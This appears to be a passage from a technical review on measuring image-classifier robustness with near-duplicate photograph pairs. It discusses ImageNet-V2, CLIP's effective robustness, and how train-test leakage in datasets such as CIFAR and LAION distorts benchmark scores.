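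On neighbouring video frames, by contrast, adversarially trained models had clearly positive effective robustness, although an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the worst frames. On ImageNet-V2, robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). Noisy Student, which was trained with 300 million extra pictures, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2 but 2.4 and 7.4 on the two video sets. Handling small changes to a scene therefore appears to be a partly separate ability from handling a new collection of scenes, and a good result on ImageNet-V2 is a poor substitute for a test on pairs.

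Robustness to computed distortions only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variance. Some distortions were better predictors than the average of all of them. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of robustness to new collections of pictures, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to such collections. Taori and colleagues also found only a weak link between stability on video and robustness to colour changes. Gu and colleagues found a stronger link, which may partly reflect differences in overall accuracy between models.

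The 204 models were also tested on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. This selection distorts the results. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 are close to guessing on the set, while for the best models each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Choosing near-duplicate pairs because one classifier gives the two photographs different answers would create the same distortion. That classifier would score very badly on the resulting set, which might reveal little about other classifiers.

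### Models trained on web-scale data

CLIP seemed to break the pattern in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that zero-shot CLIP reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven natural test sets by up to 75%. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), two CLIP models lie above the curve for standard models on all seven sets, including ImageNet-V2.

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in its training pictures, use of captions and training method, so it was not obvious which of these made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of training pictures and attributes the gain to where they come from. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this, finding that CLIP models trained on any of six large collections had effective robustness, while those trained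 on ImageNet pictures with captions had none.

Much of the gain is on pictures that would not appear in a near-duplicate pair. The seven sets include one of sketches and one of renditions such as paintings and sculptures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained CLIP on only the natural images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP lost much of its advantage on sketches and artistic renditions, while its effective robustness on natural photographs barely changed. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that models trained on labelled pictures beat CLIP on most variants of ImageNet, but not on sketches and renditions.

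Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, question whether the gain on ImageNet-V2 exists. The usual baseline predicts a model's result from its accuracy on ImageNet. A model that never trained on ImageNet has low accuracy there relative to its general ability, so the prediction is too low and the model looks robust. The bias works in both directions. When the researchers predicted results from accuracy on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, the ImageNet models looked more robust than the YFCC models.

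Their solution is to predict from both accuracies at once. With *x* for accuracy on ImageNet and *y* for accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training collection, the baseline becomes

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and the researchers fit *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to about a hundred models. The table gives average effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 in points.

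| CLIP models | Baseline from ImageNet only | Baseline from both collections |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the researchers on YFCC | 1.69 | −0.16 |
| Trained by the researchers on LAION | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| OpenCLIP downloads, YFCC | 3.95 | −0.33 |
| OpenCLIP downloads, LAION | 4.70 | 0.38 |

CLIP's advantage almost disappears. This counts against the claim that its training method produces a special kind of robustness, since testing that claim requires controlling for both accuracies. But a model that is more accurate on new pictures because of broader training data is still the better choice for identifying objects in Flickr photographs. This comparison also requires a test set from each model's training data, so it can't be applied to the original CLIP or to other models with private data.

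Faulty labels complicate the comparison further. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation pictures of 625 ImageNet classes. With the new labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while that of EVA-02, a network fitted closely to ImageNet's own labels, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. The original labels therefore understate the accuracy of some web-trained models, and any baseline that uses them has the same error. ImageNet-V2 probably has many of the same labelling problems, so label errors could raise or lower robustness scores overall.

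Later studies give more support to the finding that a model's robustness to computed changes is only weakly related to its robustness to natural ones. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP did better than standard models on natural test sets but not on the computed distortions of ImageNet-C. Conversely, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that versions of CLIP hardened against adversarial attacks mostly did worse than ordinary CLIP under natural variation.

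ImageNet-V2 is still in use. *IronViT* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose vision model, averages zero-shot accuracy over ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and three other variants, and the web-trained models PE-Core and SigLIP 2 have the highest averages. This average is useful for choosing a model, but it combines accuracy with robustness and does not show how often a model's answer would stay the same on a near-duplicate photograph.

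### Harder scenes or unstable answers

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how their straight line could arise, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Every picture has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill *s*, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is

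Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A test set with a higher μ lowers every model's accuracy and keeps their order, much as ImageNet-V2 did.

The model does not specify what the probability means. For *s* = 1 and τ = 0.5, it is about 69%. The classifier might recognise 69 of 100 such scenes in every photograph of them and the other 31 in none. Or it might recognise each scene in 69% of its photographs and fail when the camera moves slightly. ImageNet-V2 has one photograph per scene, so both classifiers would get the same score. With two photographs per scene, the first would have a disagreement rate of zero and the second, if its failures were independent, a rate of 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 43%.

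Pairs would also show where an accuracy drop comes from. If accuracy is the same on both sides, then

error rate = share of pairs wrong on both photographs + *d*/2,

where *d* is the disagreement rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's error rate rises from 20% on old scenes to 30% on new ones. If the share of pairs that are wrong twice goes from 14% to 23% and disagreement from 12% to 14%, nine of the ten extra points come from scenes on which the model fails both times. If instead the share wrong twice stays at 14% and disagreement rises to 32%, all ten come from scenes that it can recognise in one photograph but not in the other.

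The two causes overlap, since a hard scene can bring a model close to the border between two classes, where a small change is enough to change its answer. Selection frequencies would help separate them. If a model still gave different answers for the two photographs in a pair when every worker had recognised both, difficulty for people could not be the reason.

Testers need new pictures of many different scenes, not pairs, to find out why new scenes are harder and whether researchers had tuned their models to the old test set. They could get evidence from both new scenes and pairs by finding near-duplicates of pictures already in ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their candidates, so some existed on Flickr in 2019, and the photographers may have posted others. Even 1,000 such pairs would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about two or three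 percentage points for models whose accuracy on both ImageNet sets is already known.

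## Evidence from near-duplicates shared by training and test data

Developers of large models collect pictures from the open web, including Flickr, so a model may already have trained on a photograph used to test it, such as one of a dog on a bench. If it labels that photograph "dog", it may be matching a memorised picture instead of recognising the animal. Near-duplicates make this leakage harder to prevent. Someone who posted two shots of the dog may have posted five, and a developer who removes the two test photographs from the training data can still leave the other three in.

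### Duplicates in the CIFAR test sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are popular benchmarks of 32×32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures found through search engines. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for test pictures with a duplicate in the training set. They trained a small network on the training pictures and used its descriptors to find the training picture nearest to each test picture. One annotator checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

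The annotator sorted the matches into three categories. Exact duplicates agree in almost every pixel. "Near-duplicates" are edited copies of the same camera shot that differ in colour, scale or position. "Very similar" pictures have different contents, but a person notices this only at second glance, and some may be separate shots. Most of the matches were edited copies.

The search found 286 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 891 CIFAR-100 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set. It also found 39 duplicates within the CIFAR-10 test set and 104 within the CIFAR-100 test set. The paper's abstract gives the shares of test pictures with duplicates in the training set as 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100, but these figures include the duplicates within the test sets. Without them, the shares are 2.9% and 8.9%.

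ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had duplicates in the training set, but 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the pictures with duplicates and 26.1% of the full test set. Barz and Denzler then replaced all the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The table gives error rates in percent.

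| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

Error rates rose by an average of about 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The only change in ranking was on CIFAR-10, where WRN-28-10 and DenseNet, originally 0.01 points apart, swapped places. The 9% to 14% drop in accuracy reported in the abstract is actually the relative increase in the error rate. No network lost more than 3.5 points of accuracy.

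Memorisation doesn't explain the whole increase in error. If ResNet-110 has an error rate of 2.9% on the 891 CIFAR-100 duplicates and 26.05% on the whole test set, its error rate on the other 9,109 pictures must be about 28.3%. Deleting the duplicates would therefore have raised its error rate by 2.3 points, but replacing them raised it by 3.2. For CIFAR-10, deletion would account for only 0.15 points of the 0.51-point increase. The replacements must be harder than the remaining old pictures, perhaps because CIFAR's makers had already taken the clearest pictures from Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues kept their new test sets small because they worried about the same effect.

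### Less than one point of an eight-point drop

Recht and colleagues collected ImageNet-V2 and also a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 pictures. Common networks with about 93% accuracy on the old test set lost 8 to 9 points on the new one. Near-duplicates shared by the old test set and the training data were a plausible cause, because the group had screened the new pictures for near-duplicates of the old ones more strictly than CIFAR-10's makers had screened theirs. To check, the group compared every old test picture by eye with its ten nearest training pictures under each of two similarity measures. They found about 800 near-duplicates, 8% of the test set. Most models were 99% to 100% accurate on these.

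Suppose that a model with 93% accuracy is right on all the near-duplicates, and let *a* be its accuracy on the other pictures. Then

0.93 = 0.92*a* + 0.08,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.924. Leakage had raised the model's score by only 0.6 points, so it explains less than one point of the drop.

More generally, if a share *q* of the test set has leaked and the model's accuracy is *m* on the leaked pictures and *A* overall, leakage raises the score by

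*q*(*m* − *A*) / (1 − *q*).

The effect is small when the model is already accurate, because memorizing training images can then prevent few errors. Memorization could raise ResNet-110's accuracy much more on CIFAR-100, where its overall accuracy was only 74%.

The count of 800 is almost three times the 286 that Barz and Denzler found, largely because the definitions differ. Recht and colleagues counted any two pictures of the same object in the same pose, even if they came from different camera shots or differed slightly in zoom, colour or position. They also checked more neighbours of each picture, which may explain some of the difference. Neither paper compares the two lists picture by picture.

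### Overlap with web-scale training data

Much larger training sets offer more opportunities for leakage. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test pictures in LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned web images. They found 4.6% of ImageNet's test pictures, 10.7% of those in OpenImages, 9.6% in TextCaps, 4.6% in COCO and 1.8% in Flickr30k. The pictures in all five test sets come from Flickr. Some matches are separate shots, since they include near-identical pictures, which often show the same person or object in a different pose. The true overlap may be higher, because the search used a strict threshold and found only 16% of the copies the researchers had altered, for example by rotating or recolouring them.

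Other counts differ widely. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation pictures have near-duplicates in LAION-400M. Ramos and colleagues found about 4.6% for the same pictures. Both groups compared CLIP descriptors, but they used different CLIP versions and thresholds. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), which used perceptual hashes, reports about 1% for most test sets but 5.15% for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

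The table shows how accurate two models were, in percent, on ImageNet validation pictures with and without a match in their training data.

| Validation pictures | OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| No match found | 53.5 | 81.0 |
| Identical or near-identical match | 67.7 | 62.4 |
| Match with the same label | n/a | 96.1 |
| Match with a different label | n/a | 31.0 |

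OpenCLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on test pictures with a match in the training data, but memorisation is probably not the only reason. Its accuracy was 60.2% on the 271 pictures with an identical match, although exact copies should be the easiest to memorise. Pictures with near-identical matches may be easier to classify, for example because they show common products against plain backgrounds. Even if memorisation explained the whole gap, it would have raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

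Leakage lowered ResNet-50's score. Nearly all the identical matches had one label in the training set and another in the validation set, so a network that remembered the training label was marked wrong. Such pictures are often ambiguous, which also lowers accuracy, but a network choosing at random between two plausible labels would be right about half the time. ResNet-50's accuracy of 31% is well below that, which suggests memorisation.

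Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because the test pictures stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images and ImageNet's training set. They then trained it again without the LAION images that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet training picture did. Removing 8.3 million such images for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%, while removing about 274,000 for ImageNet-V2 barely changed it (59.7% to 59.8%). Very similar web images therefore seem to matter more for drawings than for ordinary photographs. However, ImageNet's own training pictures stayed in, and they include near-duplicates of 2.67% of the validation pictures. Wang and colleagues examined YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of the original CLIP's training data, and concluded that overlap does raise CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

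Country211 is an extreme case. It tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, and it was built from YFCC100M. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that 21.5% of Country211's pictures were in CLIP's training data, but that this overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The pictures' captions often did not mention the location, so remembering those captions would not have helped. Across 35 test sets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest gain in accuracy was 0.6 points.

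Recent studies of vision-language models report both larger and smaller effects. In *FineVision* (2025), Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues compared four training collections with 66 benchmarks and found that 1.0% to 3.1% of the training images matched a benchmark image. Models retrained without these images lost 1.6 to 3.7 points. Some of the matches were false, so removing them also took away legitimate training images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports matches with 62 evaluations in only 0.19% of its training corpus. Both papers give shares of the training data, which can't be compared with the shares of test pictures above.

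In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), software flagged 1,195 possible matches between training and test images, but people confirmed overlap for only 15 of the 25,417 test images. Removing those 15 images changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points.

### One or both photographs in the training data

The effect on a pair score depends on whether the model trained on one or both of the photographs. The model in the earlier example is 91% accurate on new photographs, and in 12% of pairs it is right on exactly one of the two photographs. A worst-case assumption is that it is always right on photographs from its training data.

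| Photographs seen in training | Disagreement if it remembers only the exact photograph | Disagreement if memory carries over fully to the other shot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 12% |
| One | 9% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

If the model trained on both photographs, its answers agree however unstable it is on new ones. If it trained on one, the pair splits whenever the model gets the other wrong. With *a* for accuracy on new photographs and *t* for the share of errors on the second shot that training on the first corrects, the disagreement rate is

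(1 − *t*)(1 − *a*).

A stable model can also look unstable if only one photograph of a pair leaks into the training data. Suppose another model with 91% accuracy is wrong on both photographs in 8% of new pairs and disagrees on 2%. If it memorises one photograph from each pair and this doesn't help it classify the other, it gets the memorised photographs right but still gets 9% of the others wrong. Its disagreement rate rises from 2% to 9%.

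What a network memorizes from one photograph sometimes carries over to a separate shot. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates how much more likely a network is to classify a test picture correctly when a particular picture is included in its training data. When the increase was above 40 percentage points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from a set of photographs taken together. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) uses the same idea to find near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, but this required training 1,000 models.

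Comparing the groups could help separate memorisation from robustness. In pairs with one leaked photograph, the difference in accuracy between the leaked and unleaked photographs measures how much the model gains from having seen that exact picture, because ordinary instability cancels out. Comparing accuracy on these unleaked photographs with accuracy on photographs from pairs with no leakage indicates how far memory carries over to near-duplicates. Only the pairs with no leakage measure natural robustness directly.

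A weakness of these comparisons is that websites probably copy the sharper or more attractive photograph more often. Researchers who train their own model can avoid this by randomly choosing which photograph of each pair goes into the training set.

When a model's training data is secret, testers have to infer from its answers whether it was trained on the test data. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained vision-language models on benchmark data and found that the models failed on controlled variations of it. A second real photograph could serve as such a variation. But a correct answer on one photograph and a wrong answer on the other, in a single pair, doesn't prove leakage, because an unstable model that had seen neither photograph could do the same.

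Typical overlap rates distort a pair score only modestly. If 5% of photographs have leaked into the training data, independently of each other, about 90% of pairs contain no leaked photograph, and the measured disagreement rate in the first example falls from 12% to between 10.8% and 11.7%. At Country211's overlap rate of 21.5%, only 62% of pairs contain no leaked photograph, and the rate falls to between 7.4% and 10.4%. Real leaks probably cluster, because a developer who collects one of a photographer's shots is likely to collect the others.

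### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to remove leaked photographs from the test, but this requires access to the training data and can leave few photographs to test on. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on matching pictures with Vietnamese captions, reports that 401 of 558 pictures in one test set were near-duplicates of training pictures, so only 157 remained. If a test uses pairs and drops each pair in which either photograph leaked, a leakage rate of 21.5% would remove 38% of the test.

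*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan benchmarks, warns that when a score stays the same after duplicates are removed, researchers routinely mistake this for proof that the test was sound. The score may not have changed because the model was already accurate on similar pictures, or because the search missed some duplicates. The audit therefore also tests models on an outside collection, after removing any images that appear in the training data.

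Testers without access to a model's training data can try to avoid overlap by using only photographs uploaded after that data was collected. CLIP's developers found no overlap between its training data and two test sets made from newer material. But someone may post a picture on Flickr years after it was taken or appeared elsewhere. Copies are common online. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, estimated that about a third of that collection's two billion images are duplicates. Testers should therefore also check the capture date in the photograph's metadata, if it is still there.

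New photographs can also show scenes that already appear in the training data. According to *Learning Super-Features for Image Retrieval* (2022), a landmark dataset used for training contains the Eiffel Tower and other sights that appear as queries in standard retrieval tests. A model tested on a new pair of near-duplicates from the Eiffel Tower may have trained on thousands of pictures taken from the same spot. Using less famous subjects reduces this problem.

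Date limits have two other drawbacks. Each new model needs a later cut-off, so researchers must regularly replace the test set and cannot directly compare scores from different years. Newer photographs also show different subjects and are taken with different cameras. Recht and colleagues chose Flickr pictures from ImageNet's original period because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed, but older pictures have had more time to enter training data.

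Private photographs that nobody has posted avoid most of these problems. Withholding only the labels is not enough. COCO's organisers score test answers on their own server, but Ramos and colleagues found 4.6% of its test pictures in LAION. Volunteers could supply unposted photographs, but other researchers could not inspect the pairs or check the labels if the photographs stayed private. Testing a commercial model through its online service would also send the photographs to the company, which might train the next version on them.

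Recht and colleagues describe a compromise in which a dataset's makers collect one large set of images, split it at random and keep half hidden for several years. They had not found such a hidden half for either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For photograph pairs, the makers would have to put all of a photographer's pictures of a scene in the same half, or the published half would contain near-duplicates of hidden photographs.
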